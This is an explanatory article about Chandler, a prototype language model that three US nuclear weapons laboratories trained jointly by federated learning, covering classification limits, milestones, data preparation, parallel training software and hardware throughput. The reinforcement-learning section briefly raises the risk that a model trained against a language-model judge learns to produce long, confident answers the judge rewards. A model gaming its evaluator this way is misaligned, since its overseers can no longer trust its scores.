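# The federated AI model built by Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories

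## The three laboratories, their separate data and the announcement

Chandler is a prototype large language model that the three US nuclear weapons laboratories, Sandia, Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore, trained together in 2025. Each laboratory kept its text on its own computers, and the laboratories exchanged copies of the model instead, a method called federated learning.

Sandia Lab News announced the model on 18 December 2025 in Shelby Owens's article *Three national security laboratories, one AI model*. The print edition of Sandia Lab News (2025) ran it on the front page the same day. Owens described a year-long pilot project that had produced a prototype and exceeded its milestone. insideHPC's *3 National Security Labs, 1 Federated Learning AI Model* mostly repeats Owens's text, with an error in the funding agency's name, so it adds no independent evidence. Siva Rajamanickam, the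 Sandia computer scientist who leads the project, spoke about it at a Washington trade fair in May 2026, according to Sandia Lab News' *Sandia showcases trusted AI solutions at AI+ Expo* (2026). In August, Sandia posted Max Carlson's slides, *Federated LLM Training Across NNSA Labs* (2026), which contain most of the technical detail. Nearly all of this information comes from the people who built the system or from their employer.

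### The laboratories and the people

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the US Department of Energy responsible for the nuclear weapons stockpile. Contractors run its three weapons laboratories, known together as the trilabs. A Honeywell subsidiary runs Sandia.

Los Alamos, in northern New Mexico, built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. Lawrence Livermore, east of San Francisco, opened in 1952 as a second design laboratory, and the two still share the work of designing the nuclear explosives. Sandia is based mainly in Albuquerque, New Mexico, and has a smaller site next to Lawrence Livermore. Its engineers are responsible for most of a weapon's non-nuclear parts, including those that arm it, fire it and keep it from going off by accident, and for making all the weapon's parts work together.

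Because the three laboratories do such different work, they hold different records. In a 2025 report on AI models for the Department of Energy, the National Academies mention testing archives, continuing experiments and supercomputing centres as sources of the department's data, some of it classified. Livermore, for instance, has the operating history of the National Ignition Facility, the laser complex where its scientists achieved fusion ignition in December 2022. AIwire (2025) reported that the laboratory was working with Amazon Web Services on an AI system to troubleshoot the facility, and quoted its director on the value of that historical data. Neither Owens nor Carlson lists the laboratory documents that the team used, so it is unknown whether any data of this kind went into Chandler.

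The NNSA's Advanced Simulation and Computing (ASC) programme, which pays for weapons simulations and the supercomputers that run them, funded the project. Simulation became central to maintaining the stockpile after the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, so all three laboratories already had computers large enough to train a language model.

Sandia led the work. Besides Rajamanickam, Owens quoted Chris Siefert, a Sandia researcher, on the preparation of the data and the training software, and Jen Gaudioso, who directs ASC at Sandia, on the memorandum that allowed the laboratories to share weights. Si Hammond, who directs advanced computing in NNSA's ASC office, gave the agency's view. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's speaker biography, *Siva Rajamanickam PhD*, describes Chandler as "NNSA's first federated foundation model". A foundation model is a large general-purpose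 model that others adapt to particular tasks. Rajamanickam also co-leads the infrastructure of the Genesis Mission platform, a larger Department of Energy project to connect AI models, data and computers across 17 national laboratories.

The team named the model after Chandler, a city in Arizona, as a symbolic centre point between the three laboratories, though the geographic middle is some 300 kilometres further north. It is less clear which model has this name. Owens gives no size for it, and Carlson describes training runs on several models of very different sizes but calls none of them Chandler. Reading the slides as an account of Chandler is therefore an inference, though a fairly safe one, since the laboratories, software and method are the same.

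### Weights, tokens and federated learning

A language model is a program that predicts text. Software first splits the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and the model computes how probable each possible next token is, given the tokens so far. The model's weights, usually billions of numbers, determine how it makes that prediction. At first the weights are random and the predictions are useless. During training, the software runs a passage through the model, compares the prediction with the token that actually comes next, and adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that would have made that token more likely.

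After a very large number of these corrections, the weights hold much of what was in the text, such as grammar, facts and the usual way of setting out a calculation. Sometimes they also hold whole passages, which researchers call memorization, and a user can extract these from the model nearly word for word.

The trilabs took already trained models with published weights, mainly Meta's Llama models, and continued training them on new text. Organisations that want a model for a specialist subject usually do this instead of starting from random weights.

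In federated learning, the training text is held at several sites instead of in one place, as is usual, and each site trains its own copy of the model on the text it has. The program that does this at each site is called the client. A server coordinates the clients, and at intervals the software averages their weights into a single set. The combined model is therefore shaped by every site's text, although the sites don't share their text with each other.

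Owens writes that the laboratories share weights "without explicitly exchanging the datasets themselves". The word "explicitly" matters because weights are a product of the text. A laboratory that receives another's weights also receives some trace of its documents, in a form that nobody can simply read. Owens ends the article with the promise of more research to ensure that the model will not memorize or reproduce the data.

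### Why the documents stay apart

Owens describes the obstacle only briefly, saying that each laboratory has datasets that are "not easily shareable". The rules the laboratories work under provide several reasons for this, but which of them mattered most to this project can only be inferred.

Classification is the obvious reason the laboratories keep their data separate. In the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, Congress defined a category of secret information specific to nuclear matters, called Restricted Data. It covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or removed from the category. Information is Restricted Data because of its subject, without the official decision that makes most other government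 information secret. A new calculation about a warhead design therefore belongs to the category as soon as somebody writes it down. Such a document also has an ordinary classification level, which is why it carries a label like Secret/Restricted Data. NNSA (2026) used that label for a cloud service it launched with Amazon Web Services in June.

To read a classified document, a person needs both a clearance at its level and a need-to-know, meaning that their job requires the information. An engineer at Sandia with the right clearance may still not be allowed to read a particular Los Alamos design report, or even the files of a colleague on the same corridor. Pooling the documents would conflict with this rule, because somebody would have to assemble and administer the whole collection, and hardly anybody has a need to know everything in it. Under US classification rules, a collection can also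 be more sensitive than any single item in it, if the items together reveal something that none of them reveals alone. Combining the three laboratories' archives could therefore create one that is too sensitive to manage.

Carlson's slides say that the Department of Energy's "proprietary" data is not on the internet, and that such datasets are hard to share even though the knowledge in them is useful. Carlson does not mention classification or need-to-know. Strictly, proprietary information belongs to a company, such as a supplier's drawings, and a laboratory may hold it on terms that forbid passing it on. Carlson may only mean that the data is internal. An earlier Sandia report on microelectronics design, *Federated Learning and Differential Privacy*, lists ownership, security and privacy among the concerns that keep organisations from sharing data.

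The laboratories also keep classified computers off the internet and apart from unclassified ones, and security officials have to approve a system before it may operate. The process is slow even for unclassified systems. *AI and Computing*, Sandia National Laboratories' list of its recent accomplishments, reports that a team brought a new unclassified research network with more than 450 devices into operation in seven months, instead of the typical 18 to 24.

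Carlson puts Sandia's initial set of laboratory data at about 150 million tokens, which would fit on a memory stick. The hard part is getting permission to move the data to another laboratory.

None of this shows whether Chandler learned from classified text, and Owens does not claim that it did. NVIDIA's *Industry Use Cases*, part of the documentation for the federated-learning software that the laboratories used, describes training across three "classified systems". Sandia's article contains no such description.

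### Why NNSA wants a model of its own

In making the case for the project, Rajamanickam told Owens that commercial language models "often fall short in their response to NNSA mission-relevant queries" because they lack access to specialised data held inside the laboratories. He said the same of open-source models.

Owens reports no test to support this claim, which is somewhat too broad. Much of what a weapons engineer asks about is ordinary physics, materials science or programming, where public text is plentiful and commercial models are strong. For the rest, the claim is close to self-evident, because a commercial model, however capable, cannot have learned the contents of a failure report that has never left Sandia. The Department of Energy's *NNSA's Los Alamos National Laboratory launches frontier AI models* reports that Los Alamos has installed a commercial model on its own computer,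 but this does not help by itself, because the model's weights are unchanged. Someone still has to supply the documents, either through further training or through retrieval, in which software looks up relevant passages when a question is asked. Carlson argues that the restrictions on sharing limit retrieval too, since the documents would have to be accessible to whoever is asking.

Hammond said NNSA will need "an enduring capability to train, and consistently retrain," AI models on its classified datasets. A single pooled collection, assembled once under a special arrangement, would not meet that need, because the laboratories write new reports all the time and developers replace the base models every few months. The laboratories have to be able to repeat the training without renegotiating access to one another's files, which is probably the best reason for the federated approach. Hammond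 also called federated training cost-effective and secure, but he gave no cost figures, and the security depends on how much of a laboratory's text others can recover from its model weights.

The laboratories' interest in shared arrangements predates Chandler. *Assessment of Data-Management Infrastructure Needs for Production Use of Advanced Machine Learning* (Allan, Oldfield and colleagues, 2023), a joint report by staff from all three laboratories, called data infrastructure "a key enabler" for AI in the nuclear weapons enterprise.

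The project's web page, Sandia National Laboratories' *ASC Federated Models*, describes a far larger goal for the programme as a whole. The models are for nuclear deterrence ("ND applications"), and the hope is to significantly shorten weapons modernization, which now takes more than a decade. A language model that answers questions about old reports might save engineers time, but the page doesn't estimate how much of that time they spend looking up information.

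### One training cycle

Before training starts, the three laboratories agree on a format for their text. Siefert told Owens that they coordinated the processing so that the local training software, Meta's open-source Torchtitan, could read the result. Each laboratory converts its own documents on its own computers. Researchers at all three then open remote access for communication and start the client and server programs of NVFlare, NVIDIA's open-source software for federated learning.

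Each laboratory starts with an identical copy of the model. Its computers independently train that copy on a portion of the local text, predicting tokens and correcting weights as in any other training run. Because each copy is trained only on its own laboratory's text, the copies diverge. By the end of this stage, the three models differ slightly in billions of weights.

The clients then send out their weights, and the software averages the three sets into one. Each laboratory receives the combined weights, replaces its local version with them, and continues training on the next portion of its text. Each cycle of local training, averaging and returning the combined weights is called a round. After the last round, the researchers test the quality of the final model's output.

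Sandia's two accounts differ on how often the laboratories exchange weights. Owens says they do so every epoch, or once per full pass through the training text. For the training runs in the slides, Carlson reports eight rounds over two epochs, or one exchange about every quarter of a pass. Owens may have simplified for general readers, or the team may have changed its practice between the article and the slides. The figure in the slides is the one to use for the runs Carlson measured.

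## The milestone and the agreement to share weights

The laboratories had committed to NNSA to do this work. Each year they and the agency agree on a list of ASC deliverables, called Level 2 milestones, for the coming fiscal year. Owens wrote in Sandia Lab News that the project had "not only accomplished but exceeded" a milestone. This was probably a Level 2 milestone, but the article doesn't give its name, number or requirements.

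### How ASC sets and closes a milestone

NNSA's *Advanced Simulation and Computing FY25 Implementation Plan* (2024) sets out the rules for milestones. A milestone normally has a description, a due date, a customer, completion criteria and a method of certification. The companies that run the laboratories may not depart from the plan without a new authorization. Every quarter, the laboratories and the responsible federal manager score each milestone by colour and report any risks. NNSA also considers performance under the plan when it decides how much of its fee each company has earned.

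To close a milestone, the team presents its work to a review committee that includes at least one member from a different ASC programme. The committee chair then signs a certification memorandum, which must contain the criteria and an evaluation of how the work "passed/failed/exceeded" the agreed scope. The team also sends NNSA the material it showed the committee and a report on its methods and results.

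The 2023 study of data infrastructure by Allan and colleagues was a milestone of this kind, number 8554, and the team published the whole record, including the criteria and results. One criterion asked each laboratory for an example of a machine-learning project and its data needs, and the team supplied three from each. An optional stretch goal was to work out what a shared repository for the three laboratories' data would require, and the team wrote a proposal for one.

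The reviewers of that study came from the three laboratories and from Y-12, the NNSA plant in Tennessee that makes uranium parts for weapons. One of them had also helped with the Los Alamos examples. Such reviewers know the subject well but are colleagues of the people whose work they review.

### The empty entry in the 2025 plan

The plan for fiscal year 2025 contains 27 Level 2 milestones. Only one, "Tri-lab AI/ML", belongs to all three laboratories. It was due on 30 September 2025. NNSA printed "xxx" in place of both the completion criteria and the customer. The description is "Tri-lab Programming Environments Development", which doesn't match the title and was probably left over from another entry.

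The entry includes a requirement that the team document the "handoff" of the finished product to a customer in the nuclear weapons stockpile programme, but this is most likely template text. The same line appears in another entry with blank criteria, for a computing service at Sandia, and is missing from the completed entries around them. If the requirement did apply, somebody outside the research team would have had to take delivery of Chandler.

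The criteria seem to have been unfinished rather than secret. NNSA withheld whole appendices on weapons codes and physics models, with a note that readers could request them, but it published the appendix containing this milestone. The document is version 0, dated 5 August 2024, almost two months before the fiscal year began. Even the enacted budget is a placeholder, "xxx". A final version was supposed to follow once Congress had passed the budget, but NNSA does not appear to have published that version or the plan for fiscal year 2026.

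It is therefore an inference that Sandia means the "Tri-lab AI/ML" milestone. In December 2025 Owens described a project of about a year, which fits the milestone's dates, and no other milestone in the plan involves all three laboratories. The milestone also belongs to ASC's subprogramme for computing systems and software, for which NNSA's *Quarterly Highlights* (2025), the ASC newsletter, lists Hammond as a contact. Hammond is the official who commented on Chandler for the agency.

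However, the plan does not include federated training in any of the laboratories' AI work for the year. Sandia intended to develop foundation models for passing on knowledge and modernising software, while Los Alamos and Livermore planned, among other things, to use language models to translate computer code. Perhaps the laboratories settled on the federated project after August 2024 and filled in the entry then. They may instead have added a separate milestone later, but that seems less likely.

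NNSA's other publications from the period don't give the criteria. The August 2025 newsletter, published weeks before the deadline, described a Sandia AI agent that simplifies engineering models but didn't mention a federated language model. The omission is weak evidence, because the newsletter covers only selected highlights.

NNSA's annual evaluations of the three contractors are dated 12 December 2025, six days before Sandia's announcement. The *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) on Livermore notes progress on a dedicated AI system that will eventually move to the classified network. The *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) on Los Alamos lists AI among several technologies that the laboratory had developed for its weapons work. The public text on the two laboratories' weapons programmes does not mention a federated model.

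Sandia led the project, and its contractor earned an overall rating of Excellent and 92 percent of the available fee, according to NNSA's *Performance Evaluation Report* (2025) on the laboratory. The public version lacks the summary of the weapons work and the assessment of the first three objectives, apparently because NNSA redacted them, so it is impossible to tell whether Chandler contributed to the rating or the fee.

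### What "exceeded" can tell a reader

If the laboratories followed ASC's procedure, the word means that a review committee compared the work with written criteria and its chair signed a statement that the team had exceeded them. That would be better evidence than a press officer's wording. But Owens mentions no review and quotes no certification memorandum, so the judgement may instead be the project team's own.

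Even a formal finding means little without the criteria. If the requirement was to send a small model's weights between three computers, average them and show that the result still worked, the team could have exceeded it using public text and without helping a weapons engineer. A requirement that the model answer questions about laboratory documents better than a commercial one would have been far harder to meet. The laboratories also negotiate their milestones with NNSA, so they have some influence over how hard the criteria are.

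Owens comes closest to stating a criterion for the milestone in describing the project's original goal, "training a large, federated AI model across the trilabs", which Sandia Lab News called high-risk. Owens does not specify how large. Carlson's slides from August 2026 still list the federated run of the largest model as work in progress, so the milestone presumably did not require a finished run at that size, unless the team had completed an earlier one that Carlson left out.

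NNSA also commonly uses "exceeded" when it grades its contractors. In 2025 Los Alamos carried out only five of ten planned weapon experiments at its main X-ray facility for explosive tests. NNSA still concluded that the lab's contractor had "exceeded many" of the objectives for weapons work, and rated that work Very Good. These grades cover a contractor's whole year rather than a single milestone, but they suggest that exceeding a target is fairly normal in this system.

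The published measurements can't settle the matter either. The milestone, if it is the right one, was due in September 2025, and Carlson presented the results almost a year later. Some of the runs may have taken place after the review. The measurements are evidence about the method, but the committee may have seen quite different results.

### Where the project came from

ASC had been planning for language models trained on weapons data since at least 2023, when *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Deterrence Strategy* (Ahrens, Debardeleben and colleagues, 2023) described how the programme intended to use AI over the following decade. NNSA seems to have posted the document in March 2024. Rajamanickam, Gaudioso and Hammond all helped to write this strategy, which was the basis for Chandler. Between them, they later led Chandler, arranged its legal basis and praised it for the agency, so their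 comments in Sandia's article are not independent assessments.

One of the strategy's examples is close to what the laboratories later tried. In fiscal year 2024, ASC was to tune foundation models with classified data to produce a "knowledge assistant" for weapons designers, mainly to help new employees learn what earlier designers had done. Ahrens and colleagues also hoped that a model extended with classified documents could help engineers trace the cause of a defect in a stockpiled weapon. They expected to retrain models frequently as new data arrived, a need Hammond also described in 2025.

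The strategy also uses the word "federated", but with a different meaning. Ahrens and colleagues wanted a federated data environment, in which each site stores its own data and decides its format, security and retention. Common software interfaces would let users elsewhere work with the data. They suggested moving computation to the data, mainly because the connections between sites are slow. They also wanted better networks so that sites could exchange or copy data. Under that plan, an authorised person at Sandia could access a data set at Livermore.

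Federated learning also leaves the data in place, but it gives someone at Sandia only the jointly trained model, not access to Livermore's files. It is in some ways less ambitious than what Ahrens and colleagues proposed, because the laboratories can do it without first solving the problem of access.

Allan and colleagues, who included some of the same people, made the federated data environment one of four requirements for machine learning across the nuclear weapons complex. They proposed a prototype called the ASC Data Explorer that would let users at different sites find and open curated data sets, possibly including classified ones. They warned that, besides research, the plan required firm commitments between institutions and changes in how project teams manage data.

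Meanwhile, work on language models continued, and by August 2024 it had already included one tri-lab milestone. For that milestone, NNSA reported in the plan for 2025, Livermore tried fine-tuning open models on the source code and documentation of its own simulation programs. Sandia had hired Cerebras, a maker of AI computers, to train a model with 70 billion weights on public data relevant to ASC. Combining what several laboratories knew was the natural next step, but no published document directly traces Chandler back to the strategy. The connection is inferred from their shared funding, aims and people.

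### The memorandum of understanding

Before the laboratories could exchange weights, their ASC executives signed a memorandum of understanding, a written and usually non-binding agreement on how organisations will work together. Gaudioso told Sandia Lab News that this one combines the laboratories' "data management and weight-transfer protocols" in a single document. The laboratories have published nothing else about its contents.

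Owens does not name the signatories. They may have been Gaudioso, Rob Neely of Livermore and Scott Doebling of Los Alamos, the three people who put the 2025 plan into effect for the laboratories, if all three were still in their posts.

Nobody involved has publicly explained why weights needed their own agreement, but the reasons are easy to guess. Each laboratory's contractor answers to NNSA for protecting the information it holds. When an employee wants to send a report to another laboratory, a reviewer can normally read it first and decide who may have it. A reviewer can't do this with a file of weights, so the laboratories have to agree in advance on how to treat such files.

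The laboratories also exchange too many files to approve each one individually. In a run of eight rounds, like those Carlson measured, three laboratories send out 24 sets of weights and receive a combined set after each round. If an official had to approve every transfer, the computers would spend most of the run waiting. A standing agreement removes that delay, which may be what Gaudioso meant by calling the arrangement "agile".

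The part on data management is probably just as important. Each laboratory has to trust the others' choice of training documents, because it will receive weights that those documents have shaped. Mistakes are also hard to undo. If Los Alamos discovered after the fifth round that it had trained on a report it should have left out, Sandia and Livermore would already have received weights influenced by the report and continued training from them. Deleting the report at Los Alamos would not change those weights. The laboratories would have to return to a version from before Los Alamos first used the report and destroy the later ones. A useful agreement would specify who does this and how quickly, but it is unknown whether the memorandum does.

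Programme executives signed the memorandum. They can agree on how their own projects will run, but they can't waive the security rules, so the memorandum is no evidence that security officials consider the weights harmless.

It is not publicly known whether the agreement covers weights trained on classified text, how long it lasts, who at each laboratory may use the combined model, or whether a laboratory may pass the model to one of NNSA's production plants. Sandia National Laboratories plans a "common framework for sharing and evaluating" such models across the three laboratories. The memorandum could begin that framework, but it would need at least one more signature before a plant such as Y-12 could contribute its own records.

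## The models, the text and the training inside each laboratory

The memorandum governs what the laboratories exchange, but nearly all the computing takes place inside each laboratory, between exchanges of weights. For this, each laboratory needs a starting model, text to train it on, and software that runs on its existing supercomputers.

### The starting models

The team began with Llama 3, a family of language models whose weights Meta published in 2024. For the training runs, Carlson lists Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights and two versions of Llama 3.1, with 8 billion and 70 billion. The team later added Nemotron 3 Nano, which has 30 billion. NVIDIA released it in December 2025, too late for a milestone due in September.

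Training a comparable model from random weights would take far more computing. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on over 15 trillion tokens, and the whole family took 39.3 million processor-hours on H100s, NVIDIA's AI processors. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Reference Systems* lists 112 H100s in the laboratory's Matrix computer, which would need 40 years to do the same training. El Capitan, Livermore's largest machine, has 44,544 AMD processors and could in theory finish in about five weeks, but NNSA bought it to simulate weapons.

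The shortage of text is worse. Sandia's initial 150 million tokens of laboratory documents are about a hundred-thousandth of what Meta used to train Llama, and a model can't learn English and physics from so little. Llama has already learned English and general science, so the laboratories only have to train it in their own specialities.

Federated learning also requires open weights because every site has to hold the model, change it and send it on. Companies that sell access to closed models normally allow none of this.

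According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta chose a "dense" design to keep training stable. In a dense model, every weight helps process every token. Nemotron 3 Nano is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a small component sends each token to a few of many specialised sub-networks, or experts. Only about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights work on any one token, so it needs little computation for its size. This design may also make averaging harder, since the laboratories' texts could train different experts. Carlson reports no results for this model.

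### The loss

Continued pretraining reduces a single number, the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text. For a passage of T tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T and a model with weights w, it is

L(w) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; w)

Here p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A probability of one half adds 0.69 to the sum, one in a hundred adds 4.6, and a probability of one adds nothing. Each small correction to the weights is meant to lower the sum. Meta trained Llama with the same formula, and only the starting weights and the text were different.

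This suits an archive of old reports, because the next word in the report serves as the answer and nobody has to label anything or write sample answers. But the formula weights every token equally, so a page number in a bibliography counts as much as the melting point of an alloy.

A lower loss also means only that the model has become better at continuing documents of this kind. It may still answer an engineer's questions poorly. Developers usually address this with supervised fine-tuning, training the model on questions paired with good answers. Carlson lists that step as still under evaluation.

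### The public papers

The team's first dataset consists of about 2 billion tokens from arXiv, the public website where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post their papers. It includes only papers from January 2024 onwards. Meta's training data for Llama 3.1 ends in December 2023, so it should not include these papers, and any improvement in predicting them should come from the new training.

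Because the papers are public, the researchers can also put them all on one computer, train a model in the ordinary way and compare it with the federated one. They can't do this with the laboratory documents, which have to stay separate. The test works less well for Nemotron 3 Nano, which is almost two years newer than the first of these papers and was probably already trained on many of them.

The full collection has 124,459 examples, presumably one per paper. That is less than half of what arXiv received in 2024 alone, so the team must have selected only some papers, but Carlson doesn't explain how. Sandia's third has 41,472 examples and 709 million tokens.

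Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues (2026), in *From Pilots to Production*, confirm that the team divided the papers evenly among the three sites. This is an easy test. If the division was random, each site had much the same mixture of subjects, and the three local models were unlikely to diverge much. They also describe a separate Department of Energy project whose researchers divided a chemistry dataset by type of task, so that one site worked mainly on reactions and another on predicting properties. That division is closer to what three laboratories with different specialities would have.

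Carlson names equations, figures, references and macros as the "pain points" in preparing the papers, but doesn't elaborate. The mention of macros suggests that the team used the papers' source files, because macros don't appear in the finished document. Most physicists and mathematicians write in LaTeX, a typesetting language in which an equation is a string of commands. A macro is an abbreviation that an author defines for one paper. One author may use \E for an electric field and another for an average, so if the cleaning software removes the definitions at the top of the file, only the context shows which meaning is intended.

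Figures are a problem because the team has used only text so far, so the model is trained on paragraphs about curves without the images that show them. Reference lists are full of names, volume numbers and page numbers, which a model can hardly predict without memorizing them.

Carlson's numbers contain one sign that the cleaning was incomplete. The largest example has a size of 40 million, apparently in tokens, which is more than 300 times the longest passage that Llama 3.1 can process at once. No scientific paper is that long. Most likely, an author stored a graphic as text, with coordinates for millions of points.

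Carlson gives the same maximum for Sandia's third as for the whole collection, so this file was probably in Sandia's share, where it would make up almost 6 percent of the tokens. Training software normally cuts long texts into pieces, so the file would not necessarily have stopped a run. But a noticeable part of the training of Sandia's copy of the model may have been on a list of numbers. A simple limit on text length would have prevented this.

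### The laboratory documents

The second dataset is the reason for the project. In the abstract of their September 2025 talk (NVIDIA, 2025), Carlson and Siefert described the data as "internal scientific documents" from the three laboratories and said they wanted a model that could answer questions about the contents without giving users the documents. They did not say which subjects or years the documents cover.

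Sandia's 150 million tokens equal roughly 9,000 documents the length of an average paper in the public set. Carlson says the amounts are uneven across the laboratories but gives no totals for Los Alamos or Livermore. Because of this imbalance, someone has to decide whether a laboratory with more text should have more influence when the software averages the models.

Old reports are probably harder to prepare than recent papers, because some may exist only as scans of typewritten pages, and software that turns scans into text often garbles equations and tables. Each laboratory also has to check its own converted text, since colleagues elsewhere can't see the files. If Livermore's conversion software dropped every minus sign, nobody at Sandia would notice until the shared model made odd mistakes.

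The public papers served partly as a trial run. Kotevska and colleagues describe those experiments as unclassified. They write that the team then deployed the method on larger classified machines, including El Capitan, and later trained models on proprietary data from all three laboratories, but they give no results for those models.

### Dividing a model among processors

The 1-billion-weight model fits on a single modern processor, but the largest model, with 70 billion weights, does not. In a common training set-up, the software stores four numbers for each weight: the weight itself, the latest correction, and two running averages that steady the corrections. At four bytes per number, the largest model needs about 1.1 terabytes, before counting the intermediate results of the calculation. Each H100 processor in Livermore's Matrix has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at least 14 of them would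 have to share the model.

*TorchTitan* (Liang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes and tests the several ways Torchtitan can divide the work. In data parallelism, the simplest, each processor has a complete copy of the model and works on different passages, which saves time but not memory. After every step, the processors average their corrections so that the copies remain identical.

In sharded data parallelism, Torchtitan's default, each processor keeps only a slice of the weights and their related numbers. To calculate each layer of the model, the processors send one another their slices of that layer, then delete the slices they received when the calculation is done. They need much less memory but have to communicate constantly.

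Tensor parallelism divides the calculation within a layer. A layer mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, and each processor takes part of a table. The processors must combine their partial results before they can continue, so a slow connection delays all of them. Liang and colleagues therefore advise keeping these processors inside one node, a single computer within the supercomputer, where the connections are fastest. Torchtitan can also assign different layers to different processors or divide a very long passage among them. Carlson lists dividing long passages as still under evaluation.

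Federated learning resembles ordinary data parallelism between distant sites, except that the laboratories average their weights only after many steps, while processors inside a laboratory average their corrections after every step.

### NVIDIA and AMD

In federated training, each laboratory has to use a computer that is allowed to hold its data, whereas a team doing pooled training can bring all the data to one computer. The three laboratories bought different machines. Carlson writes that Sandia and Los Alamos have machines with NVIDIA H100s, while Livermore's El Capitan uses AMD's MI300A, which combines an ordinary processor and a graphics processor (GPU) in one package. Developers write much AI software for NVIDIA hardware first, but Torchtitan uses PyTorch, a general programming library that supports both makers' hardware. This was a main reason for choosing Torchtitan.

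Carlson and Siefert described the local training software as modular, so each laboratory could replace Torchtitan with the tools it preferred, as long as it returned compatible weights. They also packaged the programs in containers, which include everything a program needs to run and make it easier to install the same version on a restricted computer.

Carlson names three machines for the measured federated runs: Hops and El Dorado at Sandia, and RZAdams at Livermore. Carlson's diagram of the system includes a Los Alamos machine, but this list does not, so a Sandia computer may have stood in for Los Alamos in the runs on public papers. This would not affect the mathematics, but it would make those runs weaker evidence that all three laboratories can work together in practice.

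### Throughput

Carlson credits the speed measurements to Jerry Watkins, also of Sandia. Watkins ran the 8-billion-weight model on 1 to 32 nodes of Hops, which has NVIDIA H100s, and of El Dorado, which has AMD hardware. El Dorado is a smaller machine with the same architecture as El Capitan, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Sandia’s El Dorado supercomputer ranked 20th fastest in world*. Hops and El Dorado both came close to perfect scaling, in which doubling the number of nodes doubles the number of tokens processed per second. Kotevska and colleagues report that El Dorado matched or slightly exceeded Hops at the larger sizes.

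Carlson also says Meta scaled Torchtitan to 512 nodes of eight GPUs each. Liang and colleagues tested it on up to 512 GPUs, an eighth as many, so Carlson's figure may be a slip. The laboratories' own tests are better evidence of how Torchtitan performs on their machines.

The two chips' speeds differed more with the 70-billion-weight model. On 16 nodes (64 GPUs) of each kind, each H100 processed 390.6 tokens per second and each MI300A processed 637.8. At these rates, two passes through the public papers would take about 44 hours on the H100s and 27 on the MI300As. AMD's MI300A appears to be 63 percent faster, but Watkins used different settings on the two machines. Liang and colleagues' results with the same model on more H100s show how much settings matter.

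| Run with the 70-billion-weight model | GPUs | Tensor-parallel group | Passages per weight update | Tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlson, H100 | 64 | 8 GPUs | 8 (inferred) | 390.6 |
| Carlson, MI300A | 64 | none | 64 (inferred) | 637.8 |
| Liang and colleagues, H100 | 256 | 8 GPUs | 512 | 897 to 1,010 |

On the H100s, groups of eight GPUs shared the calculation within each layer. Hops, the machine used in the smaller test, has four GPUs per node and two cables to carry data in and out of each node, according to Sandia Lab News' *Inside Cronus, the hybrid supercomputer built for AI and ModSim* (2026). If the H100s were in Hops here too, every group had to span at least two nodes, and the GPUs would have exchanged partial results over those cables in every layer. Liang and colleagues, whose own machines had eight GPUs per node, advise against this.

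The two runs probably also processed different amounts of text per step. Carlson gives a batch size of one for both, but Torchtitan normally applies this number to each data-parallel group, and there were 8 groups on the H100s and 64 on the MI300As. The AMD run would then have processed eight times as much text before each update and done more calculation for every round of communication.

Memory may explain why Watkins chose these settings. The four MI300As in an El Capitan node share 512 gibibytes, or 128 each, and El Dorado has the same design. TOP500, which ranks supercomputers, lists a Sandia machine, probably Hops, with 80 gigabytes per H100. Tensor parallelism reduces each GPU's peak memory use, so it was a sensible choice for the H100, which has less memory, even if it slowed training somewhat.

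The smaller test used the same settings on both machines, so it is the fairer comparison, and it found little difference between the chips. The 70-billion-weight result is useful for planning because it shows that Sandia could train a model of this size at a reasonable speed on AMD hardware, but it doesn't show that AMD's chip is better.

### Timeouts and unstable checkpoints

These speeds apply only while the training is running, and on the AMD machines it often stopped. Carlson reports "frequent timeouts" on the MI300A but doesn't give their number or cause. A timeout happens when some processors wait longer than a set period for data from another, after which the software normally ends the job. A single faulty connection can halt dozens of processors this way.

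The fault can be hard to find because the processors run ahead of one another, and the error often appears on a different processor from the one that caused it. Torchtitan includes a recorder that logs each exchange of data to help trace such faults. Without knowing how much time the laboratories lost, one can't say whether the MI300A's advantage in the larger test would last through a long run.

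Checkpoints were also unstable, and Carlson reports trouble with both saving and converting them. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model and its training state, from which a job can restart after a failure. Torchtitan saves each checkpoint in pieces that correspond to the slices on the processors, but other programs usually need the weights in a standard format.

In federated training, the weights must move out of Torchtitan after every round and back in before the next, so a faulty conversion can interrupt the work many times, not just at the end as in an ordinary training run. A conversion that silently damaged some of the weights would be worse, because averaging would spread the damage to the other two laboratories.

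Part of the trouble was that Meta was still developing Torchtitan, and Carlson found it difficult to keep a working version. A laboratory with restricted computers may need approval to install a fix that a company can install in an afternoon, and the three laboratories also have to keep their versions compatible.

### Reinforcement learning with a model as judge

The team later added reinforcement learning as a second kind of local training, using NVIDIA's open-source NeMo-RL library. The model writes answers to questions, another language model scores them, and the software adjusts the first model's weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Neither Carlson and Siefert's abstract of September 2025 nor the December announcement mentions this method, so it was probably not part of the original prototype.

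Carlson reports "better model performance but much higher training cost", and gives no figures for either. Both claims are plausible. Reinforcement learning trains the model directly on answering questions, while continued pretraining does so only indirectly. It also takes more computation, because the model has to generate each answer one token at a time, often several answers per question, and the judge then has to evaluate them all. Continued pretraining can process every token of a passage at once.

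The improvement is hard to interpret because Carlson does not identify the judge or say what material it was given. If the team used the same judge for training and for the final test, the model may only have learned to produce the kind of answer that judge scores highly, such as a long and confident one. A general-purpose judge can recognise a clear answer about an unpublished Sandia report, but it needs the relevant passage or an expert's reference answer to check whether the answer is correct.

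The judge would also have to run inside the laboratory, because the answers could contain restricted information. Each site would therefore need a second large model on its computers, and if the three laboratories used different judges, they would be training their copies towards different goals. Carlson doesn't say whether the team has tried reinforcement learning at all three sites or only at one.

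## How three sets of weights become one model

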